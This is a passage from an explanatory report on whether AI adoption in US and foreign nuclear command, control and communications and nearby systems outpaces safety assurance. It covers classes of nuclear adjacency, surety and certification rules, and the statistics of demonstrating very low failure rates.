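# Is AI deployment in nuclear-adjacent systems outpacing safety assurance?

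## What the claim says and how nuclear command works

The United States is replacing much of the network that warns the President of a nuclear attack and carries the President's orders to nuclear forces. Specialists call this network nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes people and procedures as well as sensors and radios. At the same time, the armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) wherever they can. Several arms control groups argue that AI is entering NC3 and the systems around it faster than anyone can show that it is safe there.

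### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (LCNP), a disarmament group, makes the claim most bluntly. It writes in *AI, Nuclear Risks, and the NPT* (the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons) that "capability in deployment is accelerating faster than safety assurance". LCNP reasons that AI brings poorly understood risks into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) while safety research and governance lag, which makes it more likely that someone could probe or compromise systems linked to nuclear infrastructure. The short summary containing this argument doesn't measure the trend and gives no count of systems fielded or tests passed.

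The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, has come close to the same claim twice. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) says that interest in adding AI to American NC3 "is outpacing a clear understanding of the associated risks". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) says that "testing, translation, and norm-building are lagging behind use-case development". "Translation" here means building understanding between policymakers who do not know what current models can do and AI developers who do not know how nuclear operations run.

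Both statements from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) rest on expert discussion. The first came from a one-day unclassified workshop with 30 people in February 2025, and the second from a roundtable with just over 60 in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, co-hosted and funded both events. Some participants worked in government or industry and presumably knew things the public does not, so their shared worry deserves some weight. But the discussions involved no measurement, and FAS wrote that the 2026 roundtable reached no single thesis on whether AI will make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous.

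The three statements also compare different things. LCNP compares deployed capability with assurance. FAS compared interest with understanding in 2025, and the development of uses with testing in 2026. Interest can grow faster than understanding for years without an unsafe system entering service. FAS judged in 2025 that American NC3 was not ready for rapid AI adoption because much of it was too old to run such software. Workshop participants said, however, that AI already had a role in early warning and signal processing. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense (DoD), behind intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

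Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, argues more concretely in *On the Precipice* that DoD is deploying large distributed networks of satellites faster than anyone can settle how to certify them for nuclear use. These networks may end up feeding NC3 without certification. His complaint concerns satellite architectures in general, some of which include AI, so it supports the wider worry about assurance better than the narrower one about AI.

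### What nuclear command has to do

Only the President can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and NC3 exists to make that authority work under any conditions, including during an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a projected cost of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them from 2025 through 2034. DoD set out five essential functions for all this in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy:

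- **Detection, warning and attack characterisation.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars follow it in mid-flight. Officers then have to decide whether an attack is really under way.
- **Adaptive nuclear planning.** Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, keep a library of strike options and tailor them as a crisis changes.
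- **Decision-making conferencing.** Secure links connect the President with the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the commanders who brief them.
- **Receiving and executing presidential orders.** Staff turn a decision into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once. Crews in silos, submarines and bombers check that it is genuine before they act.
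- **Management and direction of forces.** This takes in the everyday work of training, maintaining and positioning the forces, as well as directing them in a conflict.

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reproduces an older DoD list that divides roughly the same functions into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Writers on AI use both lists. In either list, an AI tool could serve a function far removed from the launch order and still shape what the President believes.

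The warning function is so hard because there is little time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles. If the President wants the option of acting before the warheads land, every step must fit into that interval. A satellite detects the launch, and a second sensor using a different physical principle, normally a radar, confirms it. The system requires two independent sources so that one faulty sensor cannot raise the alarm alone. Officers then hold one conference to assess the warning and another to weigh responses, the President decides, and the order goes out. Sensing the attack and sending the order leave only a few minutes for judgment.

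How much pressure those minutes put on the President depends on launch policy, which the United States keeps deliberately vague. It does not say whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or only after the whole attack, and only the first option would have the President act on sensor data alone. At the 2025 workshop, some participants hoped that faster AI analysis would give leaders longer to think, while others feared that quick machine output would push everyone to decide sooner. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that detecting a launch is easier than interpreting it. Today's early-warning systems are semi-automated and leave interpretation to human operators, because whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

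### The always/never rule

Two demands govern the design of NC3. Nuclear weapons must always work when the President properly orders their use, and they must never be launched or detonate without such an order. Hays calls these demands positive and negative control. They are in tension because every lock, code and second signature that makes an unauthorised launch less likely could also fail when a real order arrives. DoD and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency responsible for the warheads, try to meet both demands through "nuclear surety", a programme of rules and reviews for the safety, security and control of the weapons.

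AI in a warning system bears on the rule in a less obvious way. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns of both false positives (alarms with no attack behind them) and false negatives (attacks that the system misses). Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by changing how much evidence a detector needs before it raises an alarm, but this increases the other kind. A missed attack threatens the "always" half of the rule, because forces might be lost before any order reaches them. A false alarm could lead a President to give a valid order for a bad reason, which the rule, read literally, does not forbid. Every code and lock would work as designed and would not prevent the resulting catastrophe. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear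 War* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of DoD's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that AI which merges many data sources into one picture may give leaders "false confidence" in that picture.

### From analogue to digital

The network's last significant upgrade came in the 1980s, according to Cortino and Murphy, and many of its components still use analogue technology that DoD is only now replacing with digital equipment. New infrared warning satellites will replace the current ones, and new hardened communications satellites are also planned. A new flying command post should enter service in the mid to late 2030s. The old analogue equipment has one safety benefit, which is that it gives hackers less to attack. Hays places much of the new cyber risk at the points where old and digital parts meet.

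AI would also be impractical in these systems without digital equipment. DoD named "advanced decision support technology" among the measures it might take to protect the next generation of NC3, and the planned communications satellites have an open design that would allow AI to be added later. Participants in the 2025 FAS workshop saw the slow pace of modernisation as an opportunity, because designers can still choose where AI belongs before they settle the hardware. The slow pace also means the claim could be wrong about today's NC3 but become right as the new equipment arrives.

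### Testing, certification and assurance

People often use "testing", "test and evaluation", "certification" and "assurance" as if they meant the same thing. Suppose an engineer writes software that judges whether a radar track is a missile. Testing means running it on real or simulated tracks and counting its mistakes. The military's process, test and evaluation (T&E), also covers how the system performs under realistic operating conditions. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body, after examining the results, that the software meets a set standard and may do a given job. Assurance is justified confidence that the software is acceptably safe for that job, and it must rest on evidence that others can check.

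Any of these can exist without the others. Software can pass tests that were too easy, and an official can sign a certificate on thin evidence. Assurance for one job may also be worth very little in another. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, argues this last point in a Cipher Brief opinion piece, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He wants DoD to accredit models for specific uses, with statistical scores for each mission, rather than declare a model safe for all government use.

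NC3 systems are supposed to meet a very high standard. Hays describes NC3 certification as a formal process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended, even in a crisis or under attack, and adds no ambiguity, error or vulnerability to the chain of command. The current infrared warning satellites have this certification. The rules for certification are classified, so outsiders can learn that a system has passed but not what requirements it had to meet. This complicates the dispute, because a lack of public evidence of assurance could mean that the assurance is missing or only that it is secret.

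### Narrow and general-purpose AI

"AI" covers several technologies. The oldest kind follows rules that programmers wrote by hand, and the Federation of American Scientists says this kind of software is used to merge data for early warning. Machine learning systems instead find patterns in training examples and apply them to new cases. The missile-track software above would be *narrow* machine learning if its engineer trained it on past tracks. It has one well-defined task, a known type of input, and answers that are either right or wrong, so a tester can count its errors.

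A *general-purpose model*, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be used for open-ended work. An officer could use the same model to tidy a maintenance log and to summarise sensor reports, but good results on the log would be little evidence that its summaries were reliable. Participants in the 2026 roundtable called such models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others that look similar. They also worried about function creep, in which staff gradually start using a tool for more sensitive tasks than it was approved for.

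### Four questions inside the claim

The 2026 roundtable ended with the advice to "specify the function, specify the system, specify the human role" before judging the risk. Following this advice splits the claim that AI deployment is outpacing safety assurance into four questions.

1. **Which systems?** A tool that schedules repairs and a filter for missile warnings can both count as AI in the nuclear enterprise, though a failure in the first delays a repair and a failure in the second could mislead a President. The border of the enterprise is itself unclear. Hays notes that the military uses its nuclear-certified communications satellites mainly for conventional traffic, and according to the Arms Control Association the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems.
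2. **What assurance?** Someone has to say how much evidence is enough for a given use. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no agreed American metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3. Congress has put a statement of policy into law that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, but the statement is a principle and supplies no test.
3. **What does "outpacing" mean?** It might mean that new deployments outnumber new evaluations, or that the difference between the assurance systems need and the assurance they have is growing. Some people seem to mean only that such a difference exists. A large gap that is shrinking would satisfy this last reading and contradict the one before it.
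4. **What does the record show?** Deployment orders, testing staff, published evaluations and accidents all leave some public trace, most of it American. Classification removes an unknown share, and it probably removes most where the stakes are highest.

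## Which systems are nuclear-adjacent and what AI they contain

The term "nuclear-adjacent" has no settled meaning. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, the outline of a project on limiting the risks of AI in nuclear operations, mentions military leaders' calls for AI in "nuclear or nuclear-adjacent military computer systems" but doesn't define the term. Membership of NC3 can't serve as a substitute, because countries define NC3 differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure behind all the functions described earlier. An early-warning radar could therefore belong to NC3 in one country but not in the other.

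Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI director, argues for a broader scope in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He says people need to understand thoroughly how AI affects anything that touches nuclear command, from equipment to procedures. That is a sensible goal for a safety review, but almost everything a modern military owns connects to nuclear command somewhere.

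A more useful definition is based on consequences. A system is nuclear-adjacent if a wrong output from it could change a nuclear decision, a nuclear force or a weapon. Producing no output when the system should have produced one also counts as a wrong output. The fewer independent checks the error would have to get past, the closer the system is.

Checks are independent only if they fail for unrelated reasons. If one check lets a wrong output through one time in ten, two independent checks of that quality let it through one time in a hundred. But two officers who read the same AI summary and have no other data may well miss the same mistake, and then their two checks together still let a wrong output through close to one time in ten.

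### From launch authority to the laboratory

Participants in the 2026 Federation of American Scientists roundtable divided AI in the nuclear enterprise into eight uses by function. Research and development includes simulating nuclear explosions and how warheads age. Situation monitoring covers collecting and merging sensor data, including for early warning of a launch. Decision-making includes support for leadership conferences and advice to the President, while planning includes drafting and auditing operational plans and targeting procedures. Communications covers routing messages. Diagnostics and maintenance covers monitoring equipment and predicting faults, and force management covers training, logistics and deployments. Force direction ranges from more resilient communications to a fully automated launch authority.

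The adjacency test orders the same ground by distance from harm and gives five classes:

| Class | What a wrong output could do | What stands in the way | FAS uses in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authority | Start or prevent a nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Force direction, at its extreme |
| Warning, planning and communications | Mislead the President about an attack, distort a strike option, delay an order | A second type of sensor, officers' conferences, parallel message routes | Situation monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, the rest of force direction |
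| Conventional intelligence and battle management | Misreport an adversary's nuclear forces, or prompt a strike close to them | Analysts and commanders, perhaps with no nuclear review | Part of situation monitoring |
| Maintenance and logistics | Leave missiles or radios unfit, or lose track of a weapon | Inspections, inventories, functional tests | Diagnostics and maintenance, force management |
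| Weapons laboratories | Misjudge how a warhead ages or performs | Scientific review, past test data, yearly assessment of the stockpile | Research and development |

The entry in the top row is "Almost nothing" even though crews authenticate orders. The crews would stop a forged message, but they have no way to know when a genuine order is based on a mistake.

The FAS list and the five classes agree about the extremes. Roundtable participants thought research and development less risky and said that AI decision support could present extreme risks. The two schemes differ on the systems in between. Situation monitoring includes both the software behind a missile-warning radar and the software that sorts routine satellite photographs, although the radar software bears much more directly on a presidential conference. The FAS list also has no obvious place for a conventional battle-management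 tool that informs the same commanders. SIPRI (2025) warns that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even from outside nuclear weapon systems, for example by shortening decision time or biasing a decision-maker towards acting.

Distance doesn't measure how much damage an undetected error would do. A mistake in a model of warhead ageing would have to go unnoticed through years of review, but it could then affect every warhead of that type.

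### Hard cases

Nuclear adjacency depends on what each piece of software does, so a satellite network that serves both conventional and nuclear missions can't be classified as a whole. Software that picks out vehicles on a conventional battlefield is remote from nuclear decisions until its output starts to feed missile warning. Officials are interested in such sources. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in October 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*), Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM and now its commander, called adding non-traditional sensors to the warning system "mission critical and cost-effective". He did not mention AI in that answer. The committee noted in its question that STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning system, while US Space Command runs the sensors and the software that fuses their data.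 The organisation that adopts a new tool may therefore not be the one responsible for the result.

The same satellites also carry orders to the nuclear forces. Each order goes out by several routes at once, so one bad link does little harm. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, who wants AI to work out the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces. That protection remains if the message still travels by the other routes too, but if the AI's choice replaces them, one piece of software can stop the order altogether.

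A chatbot can be nuclear-adjacent for some uses and not for others, and a list of approved software is not enough to identify those uses. If a nuclear planner asks a chatbot on a classified network to summarise reports on an adversary's air defences, a mistake in the summary might shape a bomber's route in a strike option. Reviewers would probably catch the mistake if they went back to the original reports, but probably not if they worked from the summary. Asking the same chatbot to shorten an email would not bring it any closer to a weapon. The distinction matters in practice because DoD has department-wide chatbots.

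A maintenance predictor for missiles looks much safer. If it rates a failing guidance unit as healthy, the next inspection or functional test should find the fault, and only one missile is unfit in the meantime. But the predictor would lose this main check if it seemed to work so well that the Air Force inspected less often. Because one model would assess the whole fleet, a kind of fault it misses could then leave many missiles unfit at once, which threatens the "always" half of the always/never rule.

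Cyber tools are harder to classify. A defensive program that only flags suspicious traffic leaves an analyst to decide what to do. A program that can disconnect a machine by itself is attractive because cyberattacks happen quickly, but a false alarm could lead it to cut a warning or command link without anyone checking first. Attack tools are outside the nuclear enterprise, but Su and colleagues count AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons that could target NC3 among the main dangers to nuclear stability, partly because states without nuclear weapons could acquire them. An attack on a conventional command network might also spread to a nuclear one if the two share equipment.

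A state's attack tools meet the adjacency test if they could reach an adversary's NC3, even if nobody intended them to. The state that builds such a tool can test whether it stays away from nuclear networks, but it cannot test the tools its adversaries build.

### Function creep and firebreaks

The planner's chatbot is an example of function creep, in which AI enters nuclear planning without anyone deciding to put it there. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff, describes a more deliberate path in a paper for the 2026 roundtable of the Federation of American Scientists. The President's aid for urgent nuclear decisions is a binder of reference material called the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or "Black Book". Staff could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then software that guesses what information the President is looking for,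 and eventually software that recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Long thinks each step could be reasonable but probably moves the aid towards the risky end of the scale. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one would see only small changes.

FAS proposes an administrative firebreak that would prevent agencies from moving a tool from support work to riskier decision functions without new review, testing and policy authorisation. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are preparing a longer list of such measures. They plan to test them in exercises for American conditions, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that militaries should have to report regularly on their AI-assisted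 tools in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits.

Firebreaks should work best where a new task requires something an administrator controls, such as a data feed or an account on another network. They are weaker against an officer who copies text from one window into another. They also would not cover the maintenance predictor, which keeps its old task while the checks around it are removed, unless the rules make a cut in inspections a reason to review the software again.

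### What the United States has in use and what it plans

American officials firmly reject any AI role in launch authority. TWZ quotes General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, as saying in November 2024 that his headquarters did not have and never would have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. No public evidence contradicts him. Long raises the possibility that AI could reassign weapons during an attack, for instance when a missile fails at launch and another could cover its target. He considers this among the riskier uses of AI even if it required presidential authorisation, and he presents it as an idea, not as anyone's plan.

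Public sources disagree about whether early-warning systems already use AI. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of it. Agahi, writing in November 2026, treats AI in early warning as a future improvement. Much of this disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. According to Long, the military already processes infrared and radar data with a high degree of automation, and whether that counts as AI depends on whether hand-written rules do. None of the three sources names a machine-learning model in operational use for early warning. Long also expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk from the existing semi-automated process, but he gives no error rate for either.

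Planning is the clearest example of machine learning in regular use. Long writes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses machine-learning tools for much of its initial processing of satellite images, because there are far more images than people could examine. Much American targeting, including nuclear targeting, is based on those images, so the tools already influence nuclear plans even though the agency serves the whole military. Long says that this has not led to risky results so far and that the tools may help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. That record is weak evidence about nuclear targets, however, because no strikes have tested whether they were identified correctly.

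STRATCOM's own statements mostly describe intentions. In a 2024 speech that STRATCOM published, Cotton said the command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. That October he also spoke of developing AI-enabled decision support tools that humans would lead. A month later he said he wanted AI to help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his forces. He said that if a President asked for a new option, he would rather come back with choices in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

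In a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, Cotton went further, saying that STRATCOM *will* use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. He also said that it needed data scientists, and that digital engineering offered a chance to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture. That wording suggests adoption had not got very far. Correll's answers of October 2025 repeat the line about all possible technologies almost word for word. In August 2026, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, he included the integration of AI and autonomous systems in a list of things the Pentagon is doing while it modernises NC3. It is unclear from the list whether any of that AI will go into NC3. Neither commander named an AI tool in service in any of these statements.

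Air Force and Space Force officers have been more specific about what they would like, such as Neuman's message routing. At the same 2025 symposium, Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested that AI could predict when NC3 equipment will need maintenance and detect trends in cyber threats. She described these as possible uses and called for robust testing, validation and oversight.

NC3 cybersecurity seems to be further along. Scharre and Depp identify it as an area where work on nuclear AI has continued. Correll told the Senate that DoD had made "tremendous strides" in NC3 cybersecurity over two years, partly with money Congress had set aside for it, though he did not specifically credit AI in that answer. Public accounts do not establish whether the AI tools only raise alerts or can also disconnect machines, a distinction that largely determines how nuclear-adjacent a cyber tool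 is.

AI use in conventional intelligence and planning is much better established. Scharre and Depp write that the Pentagon used it in recent operations in Iran. Some commercial products in this class also come close to nuclear questions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account from June 2026, describes Rhombus Power, which won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. The company reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 percent) were accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how well the product gives warning, because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed events and combines hard predictions with easy ones.

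The New Republic warns about such tools because of "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an adversary's missiles before they take off, by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. A false prediction of a launch could prompt an attack on nuclear forces that were doing nothing unusual. The tool could therefore start a nuclear crisis without being connected to American nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell whether AI is already used in maintenance and logistics or only could be. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists several American systems where AI "may have been" or is being integrated for diagnostics, maintenance or planning. They include a communications terminal for strategic aircrews, the Air Force's portion of NC3, and the B-52H bomber. Long thinks AI is most likely to be useful at low risk in force management, since it resembles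 civilian logistics. He thinks it might even prevent errors like the Air Force's mishandling of nuclear weapons and components in 2007, though that example also shows that a logistics failure can involve an actual weapon.

The strongest evidence of AI use inside the nuclear enterprise comes from the weapons laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses AI to model warheads. One method is to build a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of an existing weapon, and use it to study how the weapon ages and performs. NNSA also hopes to develop new weapons faster. Saalman adds that the national laboratories use OpenAI's models and that NNSA takes part in the Genesis Mission, a government programme that applies AI to science.

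For these uses, scientists can check an AI model's results against data from nuclear tests. The United States has more of this data than any other country, according to Long. STRATCOM also takes part in a yearly assessment of the stockpile, which Correll considers effective at finding problems. The memo rates these uses as less risky than AI in warning or decision support, but notes that a poorly secured model could leak technical data about the weapons. NNSA, which uses advanced models itself, is one of the few bodies with the knowledge to test them on nuclear subjects. It leads some of the government's safety tests of commercial AI models, to find out whether they could help someone cause nuclear or radiological harm.

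Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations is a low priority for DoD, which fits this record well. Officials have mostly described AI in NC3 as something still to come, while AI for intelligence and office work is already in service. But AI can still influence nuclear decisions, because intelligence analysis and planning, which Scharre and Depp name among the department's main interests, produce information that nuclear commanders also rely on. The satellite images are an example. AI may be entering NC3 slowly while a growing share of the information that reaches NC3 has already been processed by AI elsewhere.

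### Other nuclear-armed states

The record is thinner outside the United States and depends more on secondary sources. Saalman compared China, India and the United States using official documents and technical, media and industry reports. The United States publishes far more than China, which comes second. The American list is therefore long partly because the United States is more open.

Saalman lists AI in the guidance of China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, and in its radars, early-warning platforms and H-6N bomber, where it supports decision-making and situational awareness. She also lists drones, uncrewed vessels and a cruise missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Many of these systems also have conventional roles. She is more tentative about Chinese nuclear command itself, writing only that AI would "ostensibly" help the rocket force sift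 data and pass on information. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but its November 2025 arms control white paper returned to an older, vaguer formula about human control of "relevant weapon systems".

India's official sources deal mainly with civil nuclear plants or theoretical uses. But Saalman finds indications that manufacturers use AI to produce the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, and that the navy's system for managing equipment on its next warships, including nuclear vessels, contains AI. The ship system belongs to the maintenance and logistics class, and missile production fits best there too, since a mistake could leave missiles unfit. She judges that India's AI-related weapons are not strongly tied to its nuclear forces but could have nuclear uses later.

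Her survey does not cover Russia, where the best-known example of nuclear automation dates from the Soviet era. Long explains that the Soviet leadership built a semi-automated system called Perimetr because it had no clear line of succession and did not trust its officers enough to delegate launch authority to them. Once someone had activated Perimetr and certain conditions held, it would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. The system predates modern machine learning, but it shows why a government might want automation at the top of the scale, where most others refuse it.

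Most public information about Britain and France concerns policy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists both, along with China and the United States, among the states that have promised human control over launch. Long thinks Britain, France and Russia might benefit from AI in warhead design because of the data they hold, but this is a forecast.

Little is public about AI in Pakistan's nuclear forces, though more is known about AI used to monitor them from outside. Rhombus officials told Politico, according to The New Republic, that their software had helped calm a crisis between the country and India. They said it had recognised what was happening at some of Pakistan's bases, which others might have misread as a nuclear escalation. This is the company's account of its own product. If it is accurate, a commercial intelligence tool has already affected how outsiders interpreted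 a nuclear-armed state's intentions in a crisis.

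## How safety is shown when failures must be extremely rare

An assurance argument starts with a stated use. For the program described earlier that judges whether a radar track is a missile, this might be flagging possible missiles for a duty officer who always has a second sensor to consult. The argument must also include a tolerable failure rate, which is how often the program may be wrong in that use, and evidence that it is wrong no more often than that. Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and that person should not be the developer or anyone else with a stake in a favorable judgment.

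These parts depend on each other. If the Air Force withdrew the second sensor, the program and its test results would not change, but the officer could tolerate far fewer mistakes, so evidence that had been sufficient would no longer be enough.

The failure rate also needs a unit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) distinguishes a rate of failures over time, which suits equipment that runs continuously, from a probability of failure on demand, which suits equipment needed only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system. A warning system needs both figures, because it could raise a false alarm at any time but could miss an attack only when one occurs.

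### Why one error in a million can be too many

A hypothetical classifier examines sensor data once a minute. It detects 99% of real attacks and raises one false alarm per million assessments. Real attacks are very rare, so suppose that one assessment in a billion coincides with one. If the classifier raises an alarm, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

A billion assessments would include about one real attack, which the classifier would almost certainly catch, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. The formula for this is Bayes' theorem:

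P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 10⁻⁹) / (0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.001

Detecting every real event would hardly change the answer. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a billion for an alarm to be as likely real as false.

The chance that an alarm is real depends just as much on how likely an attack was beforehand. If officers in a severe crisis estimated that one assessment in a million would coincide with an attack, an alarm from the same classifier would have about a 50% chance of being real. They would have to base that estimate on politics and intelligence, since no test of the classifier could supply it.

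### The numerical limits on accidental detonation

For the weapons themselves, the United States wrote down tolerable failure rates long ago. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, set them out in a letter of 14 March 1968 to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was then responsible for the warheads. Two engineers at Sandia National Laboratories quote his criteria: Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, and Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The limits apply to a premature nuclear detonation that results from a malfunction in the weapon's components before it receives its "prearm" signal, the first step towards authorised use:

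- In normal storage and operation, the probability must not exceed 1 in 10⁹ (one in a billion) per weapon *lifetime*.
- In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶ (one in a million) per weapon *exposure or accident*.

Walske also required every weapon to be "one-point safe". If the high explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be below one in a million. A detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

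The units are easy to get wrong. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each weapon over its lifetime, not to each hour or year. If 5,000 weapons each just met it, the chance of an accidental detonation in normal conditions would be about 5 in a million over all their lifetimes. The one-in-a-million limit assumes that an accident has already happened, so grounding the bombers would make an accident less likely but wouldn't help a weapon meet the limit. According to Weaver, agencies in the 1960s confused these things. Some figures covered one weapon and others all of them, some covered a year and others a lifetime, and some included the chance of the accident itself.

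Earlier officials had tolerated much higher risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks* discusses a 1957 Sandia report on the "acceptable" probability of an accidental explosion, which built on a 1955 Army study. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study which assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual probability of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs.

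Walske's limits cover only broken weapons, so a launch that a President ordered because of a false alarm would breach neither of them.

### Surety rules and nuclear certification

The wider programme of nuclear surety rests on four standards, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), also known as DoD Instruction 3150.02, restated in December 2024. The armed forces must have measures to prevent:

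- a nuclear yield from weapons in accidents or incidents, or from weapons that a crew jettisons;
- deliberate arming, launching or release without a proper order;
- inadvertent arming, launching or release in normal and credible abnormal environments;
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or its unauthorised arming, launch or release.

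The last standard previously required only adequate security. In the Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, an official acknowledged that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

The instruction gives no failure rates. It defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an undesired event and adds that this "does not imply absolute assurance". It does not mention artificial intelligence, although it requires officials to monitor threats from "emerging and disruptive technologies". The changes to the standards take effect only once DoD and the armed services have revised their more detailed rules. Just over a year later, the Department of the Air Force issued a short policy directive for this purpose, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026).

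The services apply the standards through certification. Before any nuclear operation, the responsible military department must certify the procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations involved, and it must keep evaluating them for as long as the system is in service. The most detailed public rules for software are in the Department of the Air Force's manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). It covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe. Scripts, configuration files and data files count as software if they affect how the weapon system operates. The manual also covers software that only exchanges data with a covered program, and the developers of such software must consult the rules on regression testing, which means repeating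 tests after a change to see whether it has broken anything.

The manual also requires the program manager to appoint a verification organisation separate from the developers where the Air Force Safety Center requires one, and the centre must agree that it is separate. The centre writes the criteria, assesses compliance and grants the certificate. It is independent of contractors and program offices, but it is part of the service that wants the system. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, an Air Force article about a planned new edition, quotes the head of the centre's weapons safety division promising to help systems reach the field in compliance with DoD standards "without slowing you down".

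A certificate applies to a particular configuration. For example, software that the National Security Agency has certified can skip Air Force certification only if it runs in an identical environment, including the processor architecture, operating system and compiler. This condition is hard to meet for AI models that suppliers update every few months.

The public rules are strictest for systems close to the weapon, but most of the AI now in use is further away, and many nuclear-adjacent systems seem to fall outside these rules. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated people, procedures and support equipment. An early-warning satellite does not fit that definition. Nuclear command and control has a separate, classified directive, although DoD's director of operational test and evaluation must report independently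 on tests of command and control systems too. Software that sorts satellite photographs for the whole military appears to be outside both the instruction's definition and the Air Force manual, even if nuclear planners use the results.

### How much testing would be enough

A simple calculation gives the limit of what testing alone can show. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, that the trials are independent, and that they resemble real use. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

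(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would be even less likely than 5%. The tester can therefore treat 3/*n* as an upper bound, and it shrinks only in proportion to the amount of testing:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
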